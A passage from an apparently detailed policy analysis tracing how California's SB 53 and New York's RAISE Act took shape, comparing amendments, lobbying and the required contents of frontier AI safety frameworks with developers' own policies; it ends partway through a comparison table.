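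CalMatters, a California news outlet, reported that the draft was earning praise. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, commended its "thoughtful exploration" of the issues, and the Transparency Coalition titled its response *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*.

The working group received more than 60 submissions, mostly from academia, industry and civil society. Some commenters questioned whether there were enough qualified evaluators and agreed standards for independent assessment. Others complained that the draft did not define an incident precisely, or doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. Everyone who commented on computation thresholds acknowledged that they had serious flaws, but some defended them as necessary while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

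*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) called computation an excellent initial filter and recommended combining it with capability tests. It also warned against safe harbors that limit liability for harm while the size of the risks is still unknown. The final report clarified that its proposed safe harbor was for independent researchers, not AI companies.

The working group said the other changes mostly added evidence or developed existing points. None of the changes it listed reversed a recommendation. The final version included newer findings on dangerous capabilities, discussed models that companies use internally, and criticized computation thresholds more strongly. It also added whistleblower protections for non-employees and acknowledged that mandatory disclosure could raise free speech objections under the First Amendment.

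### What SB 53 adopted

The California Legislature acknowledged the report's influence in the text of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, which states that the group had "recommended sound principles". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the act as adopting key elements of the report, while the California Assembly committee's analysis refers only to "some" of its recommendations.

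The committee's description is more accurate, because SB 53 adopted most of the group's advice on safety disclosures but much less of its advice on independent checks. In the table, "weakened" means the act includes the idea but narrows it or omits an important part.

| Recommendation or suggestion | What SB 53 does | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose risks and safeguards | Large frontier developers publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments | Adopted |
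| Disclose how the company secures model weights | The framework covers the security of unreleased weights | Adopted |
| Disclose testing before release, including outside testers' access and independence | Large frontier developers summarize results and the extent of outside involvement, but need not describe testers' access or pay | Weakened |
| Disclose how the company acquired training data | No provision, though a separate law, AB 2013, requires some information about training data | Left out |
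| Disclose how people use models and with what effects | Developers state only the intended uses | Left out |
| Strengthen independent risk assessment | The framework describes the developer's use of third parties, but the act does not require an audit | Weakened |
| Protect independent safety researchers | No provision | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers who report risks as well as lawbreaking | Covers both, but only for employees with safety responsibilities and only for catastrophic risks or violations of the act | Weakened |
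| Consider protecting contractors | No provision | Left out |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Frontier developers must report; members of the public may | Adopted |
| Start with a narrow definition of an incident that agencies can widen | Lists four kinds of incident, which only the legislature can change | Weakened |
| Oversee models used inside the company | The framework covers internal use, and the state receives confidential summaries of risk assessments | Adopted |
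| Use computation only as an initial filter | Computation determines who is covered, and revenue determines who has the fuller duties | Weakened |
| Provide a way to update or replace thresholds | A state agency recommends changes every year, but the legislature must adopt them | Weakened |

The revenue threshold is the hardest of these to judge. The working group thought small-business exemptions could make sense if lawmakers wanted to protect start-ups, and SB 53 does not use revenue alone. But revenue does not measure what a model can do, so a company with a dangerous model and $400 million in sales would not have to publish a framework. The group had warned about this kind of gap when it cited DeepSeek.

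In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes gave the act measured praise, saying that it "moves us towards" transparency and the principles of "trust but verify". An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

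## How SB 53 arrived at the frontier AI framework

Senator Wiener's first version of SB 53 protected employees of AI developers who reported serious dangers, and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and academic researchers. It did not require anyone to publish a safety framework. AGORA dates the bill to 7 January 2025, while MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) gives February, perhaps because Wiener added the whistleblower text then. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that some supporters of AI safety laws were disappointed that the bill contained no reporting or auditing duties.

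Three Senate committees passed this version without a vote against, and the full Senate did the same on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Those votes do not show what senators thought of the framework duty, because the bill did not yet contain it. Senators voted on that duty only in September, when eight opposed the bill.

### July 2025: a safety and security protocol

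Wiener rewrote the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its final report. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new version as carrying out the group's recommendations and codifying voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Senate had recently voted 99 to 1 against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. MultiState reports that Wiener ended one of his messages announcing the change with "No liability", to distinguish the bill from SB 1047.

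Under the 8 July text, a company was a "large developer" if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. It had to publish a "safety and security protocol", the term used in SB 1047, describing nine subjects "in specific detail". These included its tests, its safeguards, its security for model weights and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told lawmakers that some of the subjects came from the working group's report and others from the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

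The 8 July text also left out capability thresholds, although they are central to developers' own frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added them on 16 July. In its analysis of that date, *SB 53* (2025), the committee quoted the working group's examples of Google and OpenAI reporting that their models had passed or were approaching warning levels. It called such thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers. It argued that they show how a developer judges risk, and that outside experts can check a developer's report by testing the model against the same threshold. This is the best-documented case in SB 53's history of lawmakers adding a requirement because developers already met it voluntarily.

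The committee's amendments also required a developer to explain what it would do if a model reached each threshold, and to tell the Attorney General the first time a model did so. A developer had to disclose whether it could shut down the models it controlled, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to have that ability. Wiener also agreed to annual outside audits from 2030.

The committee then approved the bill with no votes against. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", publishing them and then following them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Her description also fits the final act.

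### Anthropic's July proposal

On 7 July, the day before Wiener's rewrite, Anthropic published a proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, with a post titled *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Anthropic offered the proposal as a model for state, federal or international rules.

Under the proposal, the largest developers would publish a "secure development framework" explaining how they would assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harm from models acting autonomously in ways their developers did not intend. Each developer would also publish a system card when it released a new model. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic expected this to help whistleblowers, because existing laws often protect only employees who report lawbreaking.

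The central duty in Anthropic's proposal is much the same as in SB 53. A company writes its own document, publishes it and answers for what it says about following it. But CSIS points out that the proposal contains no security measures, whereas both the July and September versions of SB 53 required developers to explain how they protected unreleased model weights. The omission is surprising because Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy includes security standards for weights. SB 53 also required developers to report incidents to the state, and it created new whistleblower protections instead of relying on existing ones.

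Anthropic suggested two possible tests for which companies to cover: annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or capital. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Anthropic when it added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53, but it did not add the spending test. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research while earning little revenue would meet the spending test, but SB 53 requires it to publish a framework only if its affiliates' revenue takes it over the threshold.

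Wiener probably did not copy his protocol from the proposal, which appeared only a day earlier. SB 1047 had already included a duty to publish and follow a protocol, and Anthropic had supported that part of the bill in 2024. Wiener's office and Anthropic may have exchanged ideas before July, but neither document shows whether they did.

### September 2025: the frontier AI framework

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, while it was on the Assembly floor. The changes were so extensive that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee, which heard it six days later. The table compares the committee's July version with the final text.

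| Matter | July, with the committee's amendments | Final text, 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A developer with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $100 million | A developer with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| The duty | "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety and security protocol | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework |
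| Level of detail | The protocol "describes in specific detail" each subject | The framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject |
| Models covered | The developer's foundation models, apart from any it excludes with an explanation | The developer's frontier models |
| Thresholds | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks, and how the developer will tell whether a model has reached them | How the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
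| Response to a threshold | "The actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained" | How the developer approaches "applying mitigations" based on its assessments |
| Outside checks | How the developer uses third parties, and how far outsiders can reproduce its assessments | How the developer approaches using third parties |

The July text required developers to be much more precise about their tests and safeguards than the final text did, though neither version told them which to use. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The July text would have required it to publish its threshold for that risk, explain how it would test whether the model had reached it, and list the safeguards it would then apply, such as filtering answers and tightening security. Under the final text, the developer could arguably describe only its approach,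 saying that it sets thresholds with advice from biologists and chooses safeguards based on test results, without listing the safeguards for each threshold in advance.

Wiener's amendments let developers write vaguer frameworks but made the duty to follow them clearer. A large frontier developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a less specific framework leaves it with fewer commitments to break. The July version required developers to implement their protocols and banned false statements about compliance, but it did not separately require them to comply. The September text added the words "comply with".

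The new name is closer to the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave their own documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. The bill's findings changed similarly. In July, they described developers as having committed to creating protocols, but in the final act, as AGORA reproduces it, they describe the major developers as having already established published frameworks. The findings on risk became more cautious, with "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks replaced by "concern" that it could.

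Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million removed the framework duty from mid-sized companies. A developer with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would have needed a protocol under the July version but does not need a framework under the final act. The final act also counts affiliates' revenue, which can bring in small laboratories with large owners. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue would have been exempt under the July version even if a large technology company owned it, but the final act includes the owner's revenue in the total.

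The July bill defined dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk separately and required developers to set thresholds for both. A model had a dangerous capability if it could give expert-level help with certain weapons, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit serious crimes with little human intervention, or evade human control. Catastrophic risk meant the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage from an incident involving one of these capabilities.

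The final act has no separate category of dangerous capability. It lists similar kinds of behavior within the definition of catastrophic risk, so a framework has to address a capability only if it could lead to harm on that scale. The July text covered a model that could "assist" in a cyberattack, but the final act covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Under the July text, a model that could help a criminal gang write malicious software, with gang members directing every step, would have had a dangerous capability. Under the final act, that help would not count as a cyberattack by the model, however much damage the gang did.

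The July bill also treated a model's first crossing of a threshold as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General. The final act dropped this requirement, so California does not get a separate warning when a model becomes dangerous by its developer's own standard. The developer may still disclose it in a transparency report or in its summaries of risks from internal use.

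In the committee's July version, a developer below the revenue threshold had no duties, even if it had trained a frontier model. The September text added the lighter duties on transparency and incident reporting that apply to every frontier developer. More companies therefore had some duties under the bill, although the framework duty now applied to fewer of them.

### Anthropic's endorsement and OpenAI's letter

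Anthropic endorsed the bill within days of the September amendments. Its letter to lawmakers appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September. Anthropic was endorsing the amended text, because the letter mentions confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which the July version would have made public.

Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. It still preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It mainly argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. This is a good reason to make a voluntary practice compulsory. Making it compulsory also suited Anthropic,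 which would have to change little while less open competitors had to disclose more.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. It argued that this would avoid duplicating rules developers already followed elsewhere. OpenAI had already made both kinds of commitment, so the proposal could have spared it most new duties under California law.

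The final act contains a much narrower provision. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that follows the designated rules satisfies the state's incident reporting requirements but must still publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Signing the European code does not count as compliance with any part of the act. The July bill had no such provision, so Wiener may have added it in response to OpenAI's letter, though trade associations or the governor's staff could equally have suggested it.

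The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He said he could not speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

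### What the trade associations wanted

The technology industry association Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill in both July and September. In July, the Chamber of Progress complained that the bill required impractically detailed planning and defined catastrophic risk vaguely. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the bill before the committee.

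The California Chamber of Commerce and several other associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. Their July letter is more useful for tracing the amendments because it contains specific requests.

| Request in the July letter | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Require less detail about tests, safeguards and security | Granted |
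| Unify the overlapping definitions of catastrophic risk and dangerous capability | Granted |
| Exclude publicly available information from the risks covered | Granted |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to decide who is covered | Granted: only the legislature can change the definitions |
| Accept existing model cards in place of a new transparency report | Granted, if they contain the required information |
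| Penalize false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly granted: the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Focus on a model's risk instead of its computation or its developer's size | Mostly refused: computation and revenue still determine the main duties |
| Make clear that developers are not responsible for other companies' changes to their models | Refused |
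| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Refused |

The associations argued that publishing security practices in detail was like a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. That concern is reasonable, but the July bill already allowed developers to redact information to protect their cybersecurity. The associations also worried that a company might have to keep using an outdated safeguard because its protocol named it. This concern is weaker, because a developer could revise its protocol at any time if it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

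In September, the associations thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail but still opposed the bill unless he made further changes. They now objected to having to send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, and to a penalty of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error.

### Who caused the amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July and described them collectively as a response to "opposition concerns". The list includes the new framework, the higher revenue threshold and the removal of the audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

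Lobbying probably explains much of how the bill changed. The strongest evidence is that the associations objected to the level of detail in July, Wiener reduced it, and they thanked him. The merged definitions and the acceptance of model cards also closely match their requests, although this does not prove that Wiener made those changes because of their letter.

Other changes fit this explanation less well. The associations did not ask for a $500 million revenue threshold in either letter. Like the working group, they argued against using company size at all, so the published letters do not show who proposed the new figure. The associations also did not ask Wiener to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. They objected to calling contractors "employees" and suggested a broader term that would cover both groups, but the final act protects only employees. Either someone else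 wanted contractors excluded or the associations asked for more in private than in their letters.

The governor's staff were also involved. Wiener told the committee he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration" before the September amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor of the bill, said the amendments resulted from negotiations with both groups. He also said they brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, and pointed to the new duties for smaller developers, which are hard to explain as a concession to industry.

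Cost may also have played a part. The Attorney General's Department of Justice had estimated that the earlier version would require eight new positions and about $2 million a year, which it could not absorb. The September text moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, which would have reduced the department's work, but neither Wiener nor the committee gave cost as the reason.

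The amendments came so late that official documents did not fully reflect them. The Senate floor analysis for the final vote included a statement from Wiener's office that still described safety and security protocols and incident reports to the Attorney General. The privacy committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The bill passed both houses within eight days of the amendments, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. His staff had helped negotiate the final text, so he may have shaped the frontier AI framework as much as any company did, but the public record does not show which changes his office requested.

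## How New York's RAISE Act came to follow California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before Wiener added a framework requirement to SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which closely resembles its nearest precedent, the vetoed SB 1047. Like Wiener, Gounardes argued that the industry had already accepted the basic idea. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites voluntary commitments by many major AI companies. Nine months later, New York replaced almost all of the bill with California's text.

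### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to have a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm (broadly, 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). It also had to describe the developer's cybersecurity and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

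The bill's most demanding requirements were about testing. The protocol had to describe "in detail" how the developer would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing had to cover whether the model could escape its developer's control and whether people could misuse or modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model.

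The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Both could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Under the bill, a large developer could not deploy any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so a company could have broken the ban without ever releasing the model.

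Coverage depended on what a company spent on computing. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average American cloud prices. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

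The distillation rule mainly covered the smaller models of companies that were already spending heavily, because duties applied only to large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million copying the abilities of a leading company's model would have trained a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because it was not a large developer.

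### How it compared with SB 1047

The New York bill used the same name for the protocol as SB 1047 and the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Like SB 1047, it required an annual review and test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Neither bill required capability thresholds.

The New York bill required less than SB 1047 in several ways. A developer needed its protocol before deployment rather than before training. The bill did not require a shutdown capability or an annual statement signed by a senior executive. It created no supervisory board and no duties for operators of computing clusters, and it exempted universities doing academic research. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* interprets the university exemption and the lack of a "kill switch" as responses to criticism of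 SB 1047. The article also lists outside audits among the bill's core requirements, but the text that passed does not require them.

The New York bill also lacked SB 1047's rule that a protocol must state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists a similar rule among developers' duties, but the bill the legislature passed does not contain it.

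New York's bill was stricter on enforcement. The Attorney General could have sought penalties for any violation, while SB 1047 generally allowed them only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that released a model without publishing its protocol could have faced a fine in New York even if nobody was hurt.

### The signing and the chapter amendment

New York's legislature traditionally waits to send a bill to the governor until the governor requests it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. For a controversial bill, the governor can wait until the end of the year and use that time to negotiate changes, as Kathy Hochul did with the RAISE Act. By the time she signed it on 19 December 2025, California had enacted SB 53, so New York had a finished statute to copy.

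Hochul signed the June text, but the law firm Davis Polk says she made her approval conditional on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memo, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's central standards. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or specify which safeguards were "appropriate", so a company could have guessed wrong about either. The criticism is weaker for the protocol's testing provisions, which required more detail than SB 53 does. The amendment removed the vague standards.

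Hochul also had political reasons to follow California. Days before she signed the bill, President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws, and companies were complaining about having to follow different rules in each state. Mondaq's account of the final negotiations quotes the aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the industry group Tech:NYC praised the alignment with California for reducing "patchwork policy".

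The amendment repealed the RAISE Act's entire article in the state's business law and replaced it with a new one. Early descriptions of the agreement had suggested a smaller change. In December, Mondaq expected lawmakers to add a revenue threshold, lower the penalties and create an oversight office, but still described the duty as a safety and security protocol.

Legislators introduced the amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 as A9449 and in the Senate two days later as S8828. The Senate passed it on 28 January by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

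The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about 19 March, and the amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the June text was in force for about a week before Hochul signed the amendment. In early January, A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) had already given January 2027 as the expected start date.

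### What New York copied from California

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which is California's exact wording. The framework must cover the same ten topics as California's, in the same order and with only trivial differences in wording. This added the requirement for capability thresholds that New York's June bill had lacked.

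New York also copied California's definitions of the models and developers covered, and its rules on reviewing and revising a framework. Both states require the same seven basic facts in a transparency report and let a developer put them in a system card. Their main rules on redactions and their exception for reasonable statements made in good faith are also the same.

Even the legislative findings come largely from California's. New York's legislature found that AI could bring advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", which is a more obvious priority for California than for New York. It repeated California's finding that the major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks an industry best practice. It also found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", a phrase from the California working group's report, although New York's findings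 do not mention the group.

When New York adopted California's text, it dropped the June bill's ban on risky deployments and its requirements to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It also dropped officials' explicit right to see a nearly unredacted protocol. A developer's safety obligations now come mainly from its own framework, as they do in California.

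The final act also changed which developers and models are covered. The June bill would have required a laboratory that had spent $300 million on computing for frontier models to write a protocol, even if its revenue was only $50 million. Under the final act, that laboratory would need a framework only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million. A distilled model also no longer counts as a frontier model unless its training used more than 10^26 operations.

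MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several provisions of the original RAISE Act survived, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the exemption for academic research, and the rule limiting the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The table lists the differences between the final act and SB 53 that affect the framework or its oversight.

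| Matter | California's SB 53 | New York's final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each topic in the framework | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it |
| Timing of summaries on risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
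| Academic research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited New York colleges and universities |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Cost of oversight | No fee on developers | Large frontier developers pay for it |
| Regulations | No broad power to write them | The new office can write them |
| Recommended changes to the law | From the Department of Technology, on definitions | From the new office, on any part of the act, starting in 2028 |

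### One sentence under two laws

New York's most important change to the framework duty is to require a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each topic. California's provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires one that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic.

A company might describe its safeguards only by saying, "We apply mitigations in proportion to the results of our risk assessments, and we consult outside experts." In California, the company could plausibly argue that this is enough because it describes an approach, in which assessment results determine the safeguards and experts give advice.

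The same sentence would probably not satisfy New York's law. It omits which results lead to which safeguards, who decides and what happens if the experts disagree, so it is hard to call it a detailed description of how the company handles anything. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so the company could be penalized for the vague sentence even if it followed that sentence.

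A sentence like this should satisfy both states: "If amateurs using the model complete twice as many steps of our pathogen test as amateurs using a search engine, we will block answers about those steps, and our head of safety must approve the filter before release." If a company broke that promise, an outsider could sometimes prove it.

The words "in detail" account for most of the difference. "Handles" suggests what a company does, while "approaches" could mean its general philosophy, but a court might well treat the two verbs as synonyms. Gounardes clearly thought the detail mattered, since the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the duty to describe safety plans in detail among the protections that New York adds to California's law. New York's June bill had already used "in detail" for testing procedures. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required "specific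 detail," but Wiener removed the phrase after trade associations objected.

The contrast could be smaller in practice than the wording suggests. New York's act does not define "in detail", and a California court could decide that a sentence as empty as the one above does not describe an approach at all. Companies may also publish one framework for both states. If they write it to New York's standard, California's law would require them to comply with the framework's more specific promises.

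### The new office and the register

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, but no agency has general authority to write rules under SB 53. New York created an office to write rules under the RAISE Act and placed it in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

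The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, can adopt any regulations needed to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting and publication requirements. The act's examples include requesting more information after an incident and requiring developers to send DIGIT their frameworks, which the act itself only requires them to publish.

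DIGIT could probably use this power to explain what "in detail" means, for instance by requiring every framework to list the safeguards for each capability threshold. It would have more difficulty setting the thresholds itself or restoring the June bill's ban on risky deployments. Those rules would go beyond implementing a disclosure law, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge them.

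A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, its principal and New York addresses, and three contacts who can answer the state's questions. A privately held company must list its current owners of 5% or more and those from the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so it will often have no owners to list.

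Unlike a licensing body, the office does not assess a model's safety before accepting a statement. The public benefits most, because DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no equivalent. A company that wrongly believes it falls below the thresholds will not appear on the list, but competitors, journalists and the state will at least be able to see that it is missing.

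The act requires developers to pay for the office in "pro rata shares" but does not specify how the shares are calculated. If they were based on revenue, companies such as Google would pay most of the cost, while equal shares would be a greater burden on smaller laboratories.

The office's position within a financial regulator may also help it share reports with other states. The act lets it pass confidential reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

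### Preparations during 2026

DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies him as Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and adds that department staff were already working on the law. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul also suggested the state could require an AI "kill switch". The RAISE Act does not require one, and the office's power to write rules is probably too narrow to add that requirement.

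On 10 November, the state opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. On the same occasion, Hochul launched a research center at the state's Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The center could make a considerable difference to the framework duty, because requiring detailed frameworks has little effect if nobody reads them closely. The act requires the office to review incident reports but does not expressly require anyone to review frameworks. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

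DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations by late November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from that time, cites the statute and the department's guidance but no draft rules. The guidance settles some practical questions, such as when summaries of risks from internal use are due (within 30 days of the end of each quarter), but developers still have to decide how much detail a framework needs.

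Some lawmakers already want to revise the act with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. That would bring back a spending test like the one in the June 2025 bill. The new bill would also require quarterly reports on research carried out by AI and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

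## Which framework contents the laws took from developers

SB 53 lists ten topics that a frontier AI framework must cover, and New York's final RAISE Act repeats the list almost word for word. Leading developers had already covered most of these topics in their own frameworks, usually in more detail than California requires. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their capability thresholds, while SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it approaches defining and assessing them.

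Lawmakers could only have borrowed from frameworks that existed before Wiener's last major amendments to SB 53, on 5 September 2025. METR's *Published company policies*, an index from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows that Anthropic was then using version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each on the second version of their frameworks, and Meta was on its first. Google DeepMind released its third version later that September, and Anthropic (2026) released its own the following February, both too late to influence the bill.

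### The Seoul commitments and METR's common elements

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to them at first, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next international AI summit, in France.

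The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, report publicly on it, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved.

The Seoul commitments are useful for tracing SB 53's origins because both texts list subjects that a company must address and let the company decide what to say about them. A developer's own framework, by contrast, contains the actual thresholds and safeguards.

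METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Its March 2025 edition, which appeared before SB 53 contained any requirements about frameworks, identifies nine elements that most of them shared: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, thorough testing of a model's abilities, a schedule for testing, accountability, and a process for updating the framework. The December 2025 edition places the matching clauses of SB 53 beside the developers' wording. METR checks whether a framework contains each element but does not assess how good the element is.

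### The ten topics compared

The quotations in the table's first column come from Public.Law's copy of the statute. "Weakened" means SB 53 keeps an idea from developers' frameworks but requires less than the leading ones promised. "Mostly new" means developers had little that corresponded to the topic. The METR column gives the March 2025 count.

| Topic in SB 53 | Nearest match in developers' frameworks | Seoul commitments | METR's count | Verdict |
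|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Anthropic and OpenAI used industry standards or best practices for security | Take best practice and international standards into account | Not a common element | Taken over, mainly from Seoul |
| 2. "Defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, possibly in several tiers | Thresholds from all four developers, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Set thresholds, explain them and check whether models have crossed them | 9 of 12 | Weakened |
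| 3. "Applying mitigations" based on the results of those assessments | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta linked safeguards to each threshold or risk level | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within thresholds | 11 of 12 | Weakened |
| 4. "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reviewed models and restricted the release of dangerous ones | Proceed only if the remaining risk is below the threshold | 8 of 12 had conditions for halting deployment | Weakened |
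| 5. "Using third parties to assess" risks and mitigations | Anthropic sought expert advice; OpenAI planned outside testing in some cases | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Part of accountability | Taken over |
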